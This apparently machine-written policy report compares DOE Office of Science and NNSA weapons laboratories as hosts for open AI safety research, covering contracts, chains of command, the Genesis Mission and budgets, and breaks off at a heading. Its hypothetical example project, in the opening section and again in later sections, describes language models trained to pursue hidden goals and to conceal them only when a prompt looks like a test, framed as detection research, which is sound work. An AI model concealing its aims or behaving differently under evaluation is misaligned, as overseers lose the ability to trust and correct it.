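# Office of Science laboratories and nuclear weapons laboratories as hosts for open AI safety research

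## The two kinds of national laboratory and what open AI safety research needs

The United States Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, where tens of thousands of scientists and engineers work on subjects from particle physics to nuclear warheads. A public body that wants to set up a research group on the safety of artificial intelligence, and wants the group to publish its findings, might reasonably place it at one of them. Ten of the laboratories, including Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley, answer to the department's Office of Science and do mostly open research (the "Science laboratories"). Three others, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. These are the "weapons laboratories", known in law as "national security laboratories". Either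 kind could supply offices, large computers and able colleagues, but it is less clear whether the group could still choose its own questions and publish the answers after five or ten years there.

### Government-owned, contractor-run

Los Alamos and Oak Ridge both began in 1943 as parts of the atomic bomb project. Gallo (2026) reports in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, written for Congress, that officials thought federal rules were too inflexible to attract and keep scientists as government employees. Many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors, so the wartime government used a flexible agreement later called the "management and operating contract". The Department of Energy still runs its laboratories this way, with few exceptions, according to its *2024 corporate overview* (2024).

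Under such a contract, the government owns most or all of the site and its equipment, and a university, company or consortium runs the laboratory and employs the staff. Federal employees in a field office at each laboratory supervise the contractor from day to day. A safety researcher at Berkeley would therefore work for the University of California, not for the civil service, and an Office of Science site office would oversee the university. At Los Alamos, the researcher would work for Triad National Security, a company overseen by an NNSA field office. Only the National Energy Technology Laboratory has no contractor.

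A contract's first term can last up to five years, and after a review the department can renew it for up to five more at a time. Some contracts have lasted for decades; Pacific Northwest has operated under the same one since 1964, Gallo notes. But the department can also invite rival bids. It awarded the Los Alamos contract to Triad in 2018 because of concerns about the previous contractor's performance, including on health and safety. Triad is a partnership of the research organisation Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California, which had also been part of the previous team.

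Federal procurement rules require contractor-run centres to operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, and to disclose their activities fully to their sponsoring agency. Critics have long disagreed about how much independence the centres have in practice. In 2013 three think tanks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation, complained that department staff were approving and double-checking decisions that research teams and laboratory managers should make. Other critics want more supervision. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has listed the department's contract management as at high risk of waste and mismanagement since the early 1990s. In 2009 it narrowed that warning to large contracts and projects in two parts of the department, one of them NNSA, and in 2025 it still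 saw work to do there. This gives NNSA a continuing reason to watch its contractors closely, whatever they are working on.

The contractors below come from Gallo's list as of February 2026. The last column shows the share of each laboratory's research and development spending in fiscal year 2025 that went to basic research, meaning work done to gain understanding without a particular use in mind. The spending figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026), an annual federal survey of contractor-run centres.

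| Laboratory | Overseen by | Contractor | Basic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Office of Science | Iowa State University | 42% |
| Argonne | Office of Science | UChicago Argonne | 19% |
| Brookhaven | Office of Science | Brookhaven Science Associates | 73% |
| Fermilab | Office of Science | Fermi Forward Discovery Group | 98% |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Office of Science | University of California | 91% |
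| Oak Ridge | Office of Science | UT-Battelle | 46% |
| Pacific Northwest | Office of Science | Battelle Memorial Institute | 19% |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | Office of Science | Princeton University | over 99% |
| SLAC | Office of Science | Stanford University | 95% |
| Thomas Jefferson | Office of Science | Jefferson Science Associates | 100% |
| Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | Lawrence Livermore National Security | 6% |
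| Los Alamos | NNSA | Triad National Security | 8% |
| Sandia | NNSA | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | 4% |
| Idaho | Other office | Battelle Energy Alliance | not available |
| National Energy Technology | Other office | None (government-run) | not in survey |
| Rockies (formerly Renewable Energy) | Other office | Alliance for Energy Innovation | 14% |
| Savannah River | Other office | Battelle Savannah River Alliance | 5% |

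The four laboratories under other offices specialise in nuclear power, fossil fuels, renewable energy and the clean-up of nuclear sites. Among the Science laboratories, Fermilab, Princeton and Thomas Jefferson each exist mainly for one branch of physics, so an AI group would more naturally look at Berkeley, Argonne, Oak Ridge or Pacific Northwest.

### What each kind is for, and where they overlap

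The Office of Science spends more on basic physical science than any other federal body, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). It runs six major research programmes, including one in scientific computing. Its laboratories also host user facilities, which are machines or instruments on which outside researchers can win time through reviewed proposals. NNSA maintains the nuclear stockpile, works against the spread of nuclear weapons and supplies reactors and fuel to the Navy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Among its laboratories, Los Alamos designs weapons and produces parts of them, Livermore works on the safety and reliability of the warheads, and Sandia engineers the non-nuclear components.

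Berkeley is close to a purely open laboratory. Nine-tenths of its research spending goes to basic research, and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security together supply about 2% of its federal research money. Berkeley had 16,350 outside users in fiscal year 2023, more than four for every full-time employee, according to a set of profiles of all 17 laboratories that opens with Ames National Laboratory's *At a Glance*.

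Oak Ridge is harder to classify because it is a Science laboratory that also works for the weapons programme. It has two of the world's most powerful neutron sources and a computing centre open to outside users. According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026), the Office of Science provides 56% of the department's 2026 funding for Oak Ridge and NNSA provides 12%, or about $268 million. Most of the NNSA share pays for work to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but $60 million of it is for tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads, and other defence fuels.

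Pacific Northwest has moved even further from the Berkeley pattern. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security supplied 20% of its federal research money in 2025, compared with 19% at Livermore and 5% at Oak Ridge. It had only 312 outside users in 2023. A public body that chose Pacific Northwest only because the Office of Science oversees it would get a laboratory whose customers, by this measure, are fairly similar to Livermore's.

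The weapons laboratories also do a good deal of science in the open. Los Alamos is so large that its 8% share for basic research came to $326 million in 2025, more than Argonne's $237 million or Pacific Northwest's $305 million. It has a neutron science centre and part of the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, and the *At a Glance* profiles list 1,109 outside users and almost 700 graduate students there. Sandia has a combustion research facility and works on batteries for the electricity grid. Livermore leads several large open-source software projects. Its giant laser, the National Ignition Facility, achieved fusion ignition in December 2022, releasing 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. It also supplies data for checking computer models of nuclear weapons.

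These percentages are rough. The defence figure for Los Alamos is only 3% because it leaves out NNSA's own money, which the survey counts as Department of Energy money. The basic research figure is partly guesswork. The three categories Los Alamos reported are exactly 8, 91 and 1% of its total, which looks like an estimated split of the total rather than a sum of individual projects. Basic research also isn't the same as open research, since plenty of applied work appears in journals. Still, the gap between Berkeley at 91% and Sandia at 4% is too wide for bookkeeping to explain. At laboratories between those two, the part of the laboratory a group joins may matter as much as which laboratory it is, because a computing division full of university visitors and a national-security division can be very different places to work even if they share a campus and an employer.

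### AI safety research, and the open kind

Today's most capable AI systems are mostly built around large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its output is good, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from the weights alone what the model will do in a new situation. AI safety researchers try to find out, and to make harmful or unintended behaviour less likely. They test models, develop new training methods, and build systems that monitor models while they work.

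Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. They record the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a sentence and try to work out what those numbers represent. If a model gives a false answer, for instance, they might look for signs of the correct one in its internal activity. This work requires the model's weights, which a chat window doesn't provide. Researchers outside the AI companies therefore depend heavily on open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights.

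Some safety work is not open, sometimes for good reason. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a test centre at Livermore, led by the department's cybersecurity office, that checks AI models for vulnerabilities and for their fitness to help run critical energy systems. This is useful safety work on a question set by its sponsor. A study of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may have to stay secret altogether.

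Open safety research is a narrower category, in which researchers choose the questions and intend to publish their methods and results, including unwelcome ones. Most advanced models belong to private companies and run in places no laboratory controls, so a method for detecting dangerous models is most useful when the people who build and use advanced models can obtain it. Other scientists also need the code and data to check whether the method works, because early results in a young field are often wrong.

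### An example project and its five needs

In a hypothetical but ordinary project, a university team wants to study whether an open-weight language model pursues one goal while reporting another when questioned. The team plans to train copies of the model to have a hidden goal known to the researchers, test whether its tools can detect that goal, and then use them on the original model. It will publish its code and findings. One member of the team is a Chinese citizen. Nothing in the project is secret at the start, and the model is already on the internet.

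To do this work at a national laboratory, the team first needs the freedom to choose its questions, because research plans change. The team might notice that its altered copies hide their aim only when a prompt looks like a test, and why they do this may be a better question than the one it came with. If the host's sponsor is paying for, say, a reliable assistant for reactor operators, the team may have to drop the discovery or describe it as something else.

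Open AI safety research also needs lasting funding. New models appear every few months, and a detection tool that works on one has to be tested again on the next, so the results of a single grant soon go out of date. Hosting the research at a laboratory doesn't guarantee lasting funding. Laboratory contracts can run for sixty years, but they protect the contractor's hold on the laboratory rather than any one group inside it.

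Computing time is the most obvious attraction of a national laboratory. Training altered copies of a language model and recording their internal activity takes many specialised processors for weeks or months, which few university departments can spare. The machine's owner also has to accept research on concealment in language models as a proper use of it. A large computer reserved for weapons calculations or fusion simulations is no help to the research team.

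If the team's Chinese member cannot enter the building or log in to the computer, the team can replace that person, divide the project so that part of it happens elsewhere, or find another host. Each option sets the project back, most of all when the excluded member wrote the tools. The same difficulty can arise with students and visiting collaborators from other countries.

Finally, the team needs the freedom to publish its code as well as its paper. A two-week review for secrets would do the project little harm, but an open-ended one could last longer than the model under study stays in use. This freedom matters most when the findings are unwelcome, such as that a model a federal agency has already bought does conceal its aims, or that the laboratory's own well-advertised detection tool does not work. If the host releases only the reassuring results, outside readers will think the models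 are safer than the team knows them to be.

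## Who decides what a laboratory works on

Congress and the President set the aims and budgets of both kinds of laboratory, and the Secretary of Energy is responsible for both. Below the Secretary, instructions reach nuclear weapons laboratories such as Livermore through NNSA, and Office of Science laboratories such as Berkeley through the Under Secretary for Science and the Office of Science. Congress separated the two chains of command in 1999, after a spy scandal.

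### Why Congress created NNSA

In the late 1990s American officials suspected that China had obtained secret details of the W88, an advanced American warhead. They investigated Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, and the laboratory dismissed him in March 1999. In May a House committee reported that China had stolen design information on several warheads. In June a presidential panel under the former senator Warren Rudman blamed the Department of Energy's confused management for years of poor security. Prosecutors never proved espionage. Lee pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling secret information, and the judge apologised for the nine months Lee had spent in jail awaiting trial. By then Congress had taken the weapons laboratories out of the department's ordinary structure.

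The new law took effect in March 2000 and made NNSA a "separately organized agency" inside the department, usually described as semi-autonomous. The amended text appears in the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Act* (2020). The Administrator, who heads NNSA, is an under secretary of the department and must follow the Secretary's policy. But the Administrator has separate staff for budgets, security, legal matters and public affairs, and may make policies for NNSA alone unless the Secretary disapproves. The Secretary may send officials from elsewhere in the department to review NNSA's work, but they can only recommend changes.

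Congress was stricter about who may give orders. Under federal law, the only department officials outside NNSA who can direct an NNSA contractor's employees are the Secretary and, if the Secretary delegates that authority, the Deputy Secretary. The Under Secretary for Science therefore cannot tell a Livermore researcher to start, change or stop a project. The Secretary may, however, put people doing intelligence and counterintelligence work under another official. In 2000, after the Clinton administration had given some officials jobs in both NNSA and the rest of the department, Congress banned most of these double appointments.

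Congress wanted NNSA to have clear command of the weapons laboratories, and scientists there gained no freedom from NNSA itself. The Deputy Administrator for Defense Programs, who directs the three laboratories, is also responsible for keeping the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable. However, the law bars NNSA from using the rules on command to stop laboratory staff from giving technical findings from authorised work to the department, the President or Congress. That could help a team whose results embarrassed NNSA, but the provision does not cover publication.

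A study of concealment in language models would fall within NNSA's legal purpose, because the last of the six aims Congress gave the agency is to support American leadership in science and technology. But an official who wanted to cut the study could point to the other five, which concern nuclear weapons, naval reactors, nuclear safety and weapons of mass destruction.

### The Pentagon's influence on NNSA

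NNSA makes warheads for the armed forces, so the Department of Defense has a formal say in its priorities through the Nuclear Weapons Council. Five of the Council's six members are senior defence officials, and the sixth is NNSA's Administrator. Under the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Council* section, the Council gives specific guidance on which weapons research and other NNSA activities to prioritise. It also approves NNSA's annual budget proposals.

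The U.S. Code's *Review of adequacy of nuclear weapons budget* requires the Secretary of Energy to send the draft nuclear weapons budget to the Nuclear Weapons Council before it goes to the White House budget office. If the Council's members think the draft is too small for the Pentagon's needs, they write back with the amounts and projects that would make it adequate.

Congress expanded the Council's powers in December 2025 to include reviewing the armed services' plans and budgets for nuclear forces, as Liang reported in *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* (2026). In the same act, Congress created an NNSA programme for new or modified weapons, with the goal of producing the first unit within five years of starting a project.

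The Council is unlikely ever to discuss a small study of language models. But when its members ask for more weapons sooner, NNSA has to find the people and money, and it can easily take them from research with no military customer. The Office of Science has no outside customer with a comparable legal say in its budget.

### How the Office of Science chooses research

The director of the Office of Science reports to the Under Secretary for Science. Both are political appointees who require Senate confirmation. Below them, programme offices staffed mostly by career civil servants divide the money by field. The most important office for AI is Advanced Scientific Computing Research, which pays for mathematics, computer science and the large open computers.

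A programme office often publishes a call for proposals on a theme. Teams from laboratories and universities respond, and a programme manager sends each proposal to peer reviewers, outside scientists who judge its scientific merit, methods and budget, and the team's competence. The reviewers only advise, and officials may decline to fund a well-reviewed proposal that fits their plans badly. Laboratories also receive continuing funding for long-running groups, whose work outside scientists review from time to time.

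Committees of outside scientists advise on longer-term priorities. Until autumn 2025 the Office of Science had six, each for a major field, including one for computing. The department then replaced them with a single committee for the whole office. That committee has to cover everything from particle physics to biology, so a subject as new as AI safety will probably get less expert attention than the computing committee could have given it.

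Peer review gives a researcher some protection, because an official who wants to end a project for political reasons has to justify going against experts' written opinions that the work is good. But the reviewers judge proposals within themes that officials have already chosen. The team in the example project could write an excellent proposal on concealment in language models and find no funding call that it fits.

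NNSA also uses outside reviewers, but much of its research starts from a need in the weapons programme, such as a material that must last for decades inside a warhead. Reviewers can tell NNSA whether the science is sound, but soundness alone does not make the research a priority.

### Site offices and the yearly grade

Officials in Washington rarely deal with individual researchers. The site offices, called field offices at NNSA's laboratories, approve agreements with outside customers. They also help grade the contractor every year, and the grade affects the contractor's fee.

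The Office of Science gives each of its contractors letter grades on eight goals. Three concern the quality of research, the building and running of large facilities, and the management of research programmes, and the other five cover leadership, safety, business systems, buildings and security. The research grades largely determine the contractor's fee, and poor grades for operations can reduce it. NNSA rates its contractors on weapons work, other nuclear security work, science and engineering, operations, and leadership, and these ratings determine how much of the available fee they earn. In either system, poor results can also count against a contractor when the department decides whether to extend its contract.

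A six-person AI safety group would barely affect either grade. The grading is more likely to affect how cautious the laboratory's director is, because a good paper from a small group adds almost nothing to the fee, while a security breach or a public quarrel with a sponsor could reduce it. Good science counts heavily under the Berkeley director's contract. Livermore's director also gets credit for science, but must first satisfy NNSA on warheads.

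### What independent reviewers found

In 2014, a panel appointed by Congress studied NNSA's governance. Its leaders were Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. Augustine told a House subcommittee that the experiment with a semi-autonomous organisation "has failed", according to FYI's *Hearing Underscores Problems at the National Nuclear Security Administration* (2014). Frank Klotz, then NNSA's new Administrator, categorically rejected this finding, according to ExchangeMonitor's *New NNSA Admin. Disagrees With Suggestion That Agency is 'Failed Experiment'* (2014).

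The panel complained mainly about duplicated headquarters staff. Congress had given NNSA its own offices for matters such as safety and security, but major NNSA decisions still had to go through the department's offices too. People at the sites struggled to get clear answers, and headquarters staff had more reason to delay than to decide. Augustine and Mies wanted Congress to end NNSA's separate status and make the Secretary clearly responsible for its mission, but Congress did not change the structure.

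Six years later, the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) found that relations had improved. A 2016 policy from the Secretary had given NNSA's managers clearer authority to weigh risks. The report advised against changing the structure, though some NNSA officials still complained that the department's chief financial officer was delaying or refusing, for no clear reason, requests to move money. It also warned that the six congressional committees dealing with NNSA could give the agency conflicting directions. It noted that NNSA expects its laboratories to help shape its programmes, while the Pentagon generally expects contractors to take direction on tasks.

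These reviewers mainly asked how well NNSA could carry out its nuclear mission. Giving NNSA's managers more authority may help with that without giving scientists more choice over what they study. An earlier National Academies committee on the management of science at the weapons laboratories came closer to the question of scientific independence. In 2012 it described the relationship between NNSA and the laboratories as broken, with detailed supervision replacing trust. In a second report, in 2013, the Academies judged the science itself to be healthy.

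In 2015, a federal commission on the effectiveness of all the national laboratories found a similar loss of trust across much of the system. The government was originally meant to decide what a contractor-run laboratory should achieve and let the laboratory decide how, but the commission found that officials had increasingly supervised the details. It advised other parts of the department to adapt the Office of Science's methods for planning laboratories' work and judging its quality. This is decent evidence that the Office of Science managed research better at that time, but weaker evidence about today, because the department has since given both kinds of laboratory a common AI programme.

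### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which began the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up science with AI. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes a race for global dominance in AI and compares the mission to the Manhattan Project.

Trump made the Secretary of Energy responsible for setting the Mission's priorities within the department and for putting all the department resources it uses on one secure system, the American Science and Security Platform. The platform is to combine the laboratories' supercomputers with scientific data, AI models and automated experiments. The President's science adviser leads the Mission overall and keeps it in line with national objectives. The Secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 problems for the Mission to address, and must update the list every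 year to reflect progress, national needs and the administration's research priorities. A new administration could therefore drop subjects that the previous one favored.

The order's requirement to use the platform covers only resources that the Mission uses, so an unrelated project at Berkeley need not move onto it. Officials must act within existing law and the funding Congress provides, and the rules on who may command NNSA's contractors still apply.

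The department reorganised in the same month. Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science and a former head of research at IBM, took charge of four offices in addition to the Office of Science, including new ones for fusion and for AI and quantum technology (McKenzie, *FYI science policy briefs*, 2025). Gil also directs the Mission, so the official at the top of the open-science laboratories' chain of command has to deliver a programme whose three main aims are national security, energy and scientific discovery.

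#### The 26 challenges

In February 2026 the Department of Energy published its list of 26 challenges and explained each in *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*. Eighteen are mainly civilian, including fusion power, critical minerals, the electricity grid and the basic laws of physics. The other eight concern NNSA's work. In one, AI would help move weapons from design to production faster, and in another it would look for signs that a country or group is trying to obtain nuclear materials.

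None of the 26 challenges is about the safety of AI itself. Nearly all propose using AI to solve a problem in science, engineering or security. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil told staff at Brookhaven that "AI is a tool". A team that wants to study a language model for its own sake doesn't fit this pattern at either kind of laboratory.

The example project's team might find useful colleagues in either the NNSA or the civilian work. Several of the NNSA challenges include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, or tools for checking what an AI system produces. On the civilian side, the Department of Energy's slide deck *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* shows that the consortium building the Mission's AI models has teams for model evaluation and for safety and security. But all of this testing is meant to make the Mission's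 own systems dependable, and anyone who found that those systems conceal their aims would be reporting to people under pressure to deliver them.

#### Two kinds of laboratory in one programme

Staff from Office of Science, weapons and applied-energy laboratories are building the platform's core together. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026) describes the teams working on the challenges as having "shared governance" between NNSA and the department's other offices. The weapons laboratories have also taken on civilian work. Livermore leads a project with Los Alamos, Brookhaven and two universities to design proteins that capture rare-earth metals, according to the department's web page on the challenges. Los Alamos developed an AI research assistant called URSA, and a version of it is now part of the shared platform.

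NNSA still handles the security challenges through a separate process, while the department's other offices invite proposals for the civilian ones. The joint teams make cooperation easier, but Gil has no legal authority over employees of NNSA's contractors, so NNSA's officials or the Secretary must still direct the Mission's work at the weapons laboratories.

#### The leaders' case and the critics'

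In a message to staff, *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* (2025), Gil contrasted the secrecy of the Manhattan Project with the Mission's partnership of laboratories, companies and universities. The goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years, and within five at the national laboratories. Gil also called China the country's "most formidable competitor and adversary" and told staff to expect an uncomfortable degree of urgency. A partnership with companies and universities can publish a great deal, but a race with China gives officials a reason to withhold some results.

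At a House hearing in December 2025, Gil argued that a rival adopting AI methods faster could become a thousand times better at research (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). Some laboratory scientists are enthusiastic about the initiative for more ordinary reasons. Alex Jentsch, a physicist at Brookhaven, told Zhang that it had supported researchers in trying less obvious uses of AI, which can otherwise be a career risk.

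Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, supported the idea of the Mission but thought the administration was undermining it. She told the hearing that the administration had proposed a 7% cut to the Office of Science, ended billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists". The order provided no money. Zhang also noted that the first awards appeared to mix new work with older plans, because the department had opened some of the competitions in 2024.

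Ross's criticism is about resources, but it also bears on the mixing of open science with security aims. If Genesis is partly a new name for existing programmes, many researchers may notice little change in their daily work. But when budgets are tight, they have a strong reason to describe that work in the Mission's terms, and over time to choose questions that are easy to describe that way. This could change what a Science laboratory studies without anyone ordering it.

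### Who could stop or redirect the example project

Suppose the university team has joined Berkeley with money from Advanced Scientific Computing Research, and now wants to study why its altered models hide their aims only during apparent tests. The programme manager would have to accept the change, which should be easy if the new question still fits the proposal that the reviewers approved. Berkeley's management could reassign the staff, and the site office could object if the work fell outside the laboratory's contract. Gil could leave the subject out of future calls for funding proposals or move the money towards Genesis, and the Secretary could overrule all of them. The greatest danger is probably that the next call has no place for the project, even if nobody cancels it.

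At Livermore, the team's sponsor might be an NNSA programme official who wants reliable AI for nuclear security. That official would have to agree that the new question still serves the purpose NNSA is paying for. Livermore's management and the field office could object for the same reasons as their counterparts at Berkeley. Above them, the Deputy Administrator, the Administrator or the Secretary could end the work to make room for a weapons deadline. Gil could not order this, but Gil's office would have some influence if the project depended on the shared platform.

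NNSA might also redirect the project because it liked the result. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is a serious problem for anyone who plans to use AI in nuclear work, so NNSA could offer the team more staff and a larger budget to study it. If the new work had to use NNSA's own models and secret test data, the team would have to decide whether to accept the offer.

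## How each kind of laboratory is funded and what the money may buy

A laboratory director cannot simply decide to spend the laboratory's budget on AI safety, because Congress or a customer has already chosen the purpose of almost all the money. The example project's team therefore needs funding whose purpose covers the study of concealment in language models. The Science laboratories and the weapons laboratories offer very different sources of such funding.

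### From Congress to a project

The annual energy and water appropriations act funds both kinds of laboratory. The President sends Congress a budget request some months before the fiscal year begins on 1 October, and the House and Senate appropriations committees write the act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations*, Congress divides the Department of Energy's money into accounts in the act and gives more detailed directions in an accompanying statement.

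The Office of Science has one account, called Science. NNSA has four, and two of them, Weapons Activities and Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation, pay for almost all its work at the three weapons laboratories. NNSA's budget also goes through the armed services committees, which write a yearly defence authorisation act. That act sets rules and recommends funding amounts but supplies no money.

Once an appropriation becomes law, the department divides each account among its programme offices. A programme office sends some of the money to a laboratory for specified work, federal officials add the sum to the laboratory's operating contract, and the laboratory opens a project account to which staff charge their hours. Federal law allows an agency to spend an appropriation only on the purpose for which Congress provided it, so an NNSA manager with weapons money left over in September, when the fiscal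 year ends, can't pass it to a group that studies language models out of general interest.

Congress often passes spending laws after the fiscal year has begun. President Trump signed the 2026 energy and water act on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. Until the annual law is signed, a stopgap law usually holds agencies to the previous year's spending and stops them from starting anything new. An established group can continue its work, but a team waiting for its first grant may lose half a year, and some language models become outdated in less time than that.

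### The Science and NNSA accounts

The Office of Science spends its budget on research and on building and running user facilities. Its grants and contracts support more than 22,000 researchers at over 300 institutions, according to its *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. A university team can therefore win this money without moving to a laboratory.

Advanced Scientific Computing Research, the programme office most likely to sponsor the example project, is spending $286 million at Berkeley, $282 million at Oak Ridge and $249 million at Argonne in fiscal year 2026. Much of this money goes to running supercomputers and, at Berkeley, a national research network, so far less is available to a new research group.

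NNSA's Weapons Activities account is much bigger. Congress gave it $20.4 billion for 2026, on top of $3.9 billion from a separate 2025 law, according to the Congressional Research Service. The account pays for warheads, the factories that make their parts, and the science behind them. Its Advanced Simulation and Computing programme pays for the weapons laboratories' large computers and the software that models nuclear explosions, and is providing about $760 million to the three laboratories in 2026.

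The nonproliferation account has $2.4 billion. About a third goes to research and development, largely on detecting other countries' nuclear activities, and another $531 million goes to counterterrorism and emergency response. An official who wanted to know whether a language model could help someone build a nuclear weapon would probably look for money here.

### Laboratory-directed research

Every laboratory also has a fund whose projects the director can choose. The laboratory finances the fund by adding a small percentage charge to its other work, and its scientists compete for the money with their own proposals. A sponsor of battery research therefore also pays a little towards unrelated research that no sponsor requested.

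Department policy normally caps the charge at 6% of a laboratory's operating and equipment budget. For the weapons laboratories, Congress requires a charge of between 5 and 7% of the money the department gives them for national security. At Livermore in 2026, that would be roughly $130 million to $180 million. A full 6% charge on the department's money for Berkeley would raise about $62 million, and Science laboratories often charge less than the maximum. The weapons laboratories have more flexible money because their budgets are larger.

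For the example project, this may be the easiest way to begin. The team would need to persuade a laboratory committee and the director, but wouldn't have to wait for a funding call on the right theme. However, the department normally limits each project to three years, so a safety group that started this way would still need lasting money from elsewhere. A director will also favour ideas that could later attract a sponsor.

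A weapons laboratory also has less freedom to choose its laboratory-directed research. Congress defines such research there as work that keeps the laboratory strong in defence-related sciences, and separately requires any weapons money used for it to support the department's national security mission. Computer science meets both requirements fairly easily. A study of how language models deceive their users probably does too, if the proposal explains why that deception matters to national security.

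### Outside customers and full cost recovery

Other federal agencies, companies, universities and charities can also hire a national laboratory. Under full cost recovery, they pay for staff time, materials, overhead and a share of laboratory-directed research. Most customers also pay the government an administrative charge of up to 3%, and those outside the federal government normally pay in advance. The department must agree that the work suits the laboratory, won't disrupt its programmes and doesn't compete with private firms.

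A public body that wanted to set up a safety group could use this route. It could choose the research topic and promise money for five years without waiting for the Office of Science or NNSA to take an interest. But the laboratory is not allowed to subsidise the group. If each of six researchers costs $500,000 a year with overhead, a plausible figure for a national laboratory, the group would need $15 million over five years, not counting any large computing jobs. Once the public body stopped paying, the laboratory would have no budget of its own to keep the group together.

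### Where six laboratories get their money

The table shows each laboratory's Science and Weapons Activities money as a share of its total funding from the Department of Energy, based on the department's tables for the 2027 request. The 2026 shares use the amounts Congress enacted, and the 2027 shares use the amounts the President requested.

| Laboratory | 2026 total | 2027 total | Change | Science share, 2026 and 2027 | Weapons Activities share, 2026 and 2027 |
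|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | $2.21 billion | $1.86 billion | −16% | 56.2%, 56.6% | 3.5%, 5.5% |
| Argonne | $910 million | $754 million | −17% | 76.2%, 78.8% | 1.4%, 2.9% |
| Berkeley | $1.03 billion | $831 million | −20% | 86.1%, 92.2% | 0.5%, 0.7% |
| Los Alamos | $5.13 billion | $6.75 billion | +32% | 1.7%, 0.6% | 84.6%, 89.3% |
| Livermore | $2.65 billion | $3.20 billion | +21% | 1.9%, 1.2% | 86.7%, 88.6% |
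| Sandia | $3.21 billion | $3.98 billion | +24% | 1.9%, 1.1% | 84.2%, 87.9% |

These shares exclude money from other agencies and private customers, so they are a better measure of the department's influence than of a laboratory's total funding. They separate the two kinds of laboratory more sharply than the figures for basic research did. Even Oak Ridge, the most mixed of the three Science laboratories, gets only a few per cent of its departmental money from Weapons Activities. Its Science share is low mainly because another fifth of that money pays for cleaning up old nuclear facilities.

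An account can also provide a larger share of a laboratory's budget while giving it less money. Berkeley would depend more heavily on the Science account in 2027, but only because its other funding would shrink faster. Its Science money would fall by $124 million. Its funding from the office for critical minerals and energy innovation, which took over the department's renewable energy research, would fall from $95 million to $14 million.

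The proposed cuts mostly spare computing, so an AI safety team would be less exposed to them than a climate scientist at the same laboratory. Advanced Scientific Computing Research would lose about 1% across the three Science laboratories in the table. Biological and environmental research would be cut far more deeply, falling from $48 million to $8 million at Argonne. According to the American Institute of Physics, the request would end atmospheric and environmental research except for some modelling, and redirect the remaining work towards AI and the Genesis Mission.

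Most of the new money at the weapons laboratories would go to making warheads, so a growing weapons budget doesn't by itself give AI researchers more to spend. About $1.06 billion of Los Alamos's proposed $1.63 billion increase is for modernising work on plutonium, mainly the production of pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. The three laboratories' lines for Advanced Simulation and Computing total $688 million for 2027, 9% less than in 2026. NNSA may intend to make up the difference, because $6.0 billion of the department's request isn't assigned to a named laboratory, compared with $2.7 billion in 2026.

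The weapons laboratories would also lose some of their open research money. The Science account's contribution to the three would fall from $197 million to $125 million, although the part from Advanced Scientific Computing Research would rise from $22 million to $38 million. That $38 million is small for such large institutions, but it could pay for AI research there that has nothing to do with weapons. NNSA also proposed to eliminate the $100 million it spends on academic programmes, which would remove one way for university researchers to work with the agency.

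### What Congress has done with the request

President Trump requested $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, a cut of $1.1 billion, or 13%, according to the office. NNSA would get $32.8 billion, an increase of 29%. That would be about three-fifths of DOE's total request, based on figures from the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

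The House appropriations committee rejected much of this. It would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, a slight increase, with more for supercomputing and AI, according to the committee's summary. Biological and environmental research would get $800 million, about twice the request but $54 million less than in 2026, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). NNSA would receive $27.07 billion, 17% below the request but well above its regular 2026 budget. Its nonproliferation account would shrink to $2.08 billion. The armed services committees of both chambers would instead authorise roughly the full amount NNSA requested.

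The Senate appropriations committee published its draft only in November 2026. Congress has still not passed a 2027 act, and both kinds of laboratory are working at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

The same thing happened a year earlier, when the administration proposed to cut the Office of Science by 14% for 2026 and Congress left its budget roughly level or slightly higher, depending on the baseline. The 2027 figures in the table are therefore a poor forecast of what Berkeley or Argonne will receive. The proposed cuts still do some harm, because a manager at Berkeley whose laboratory might lose a fifth of its budget has good reason to put off hiring, even if Congress will probably refuse.

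### The limit on NNSA's AI money

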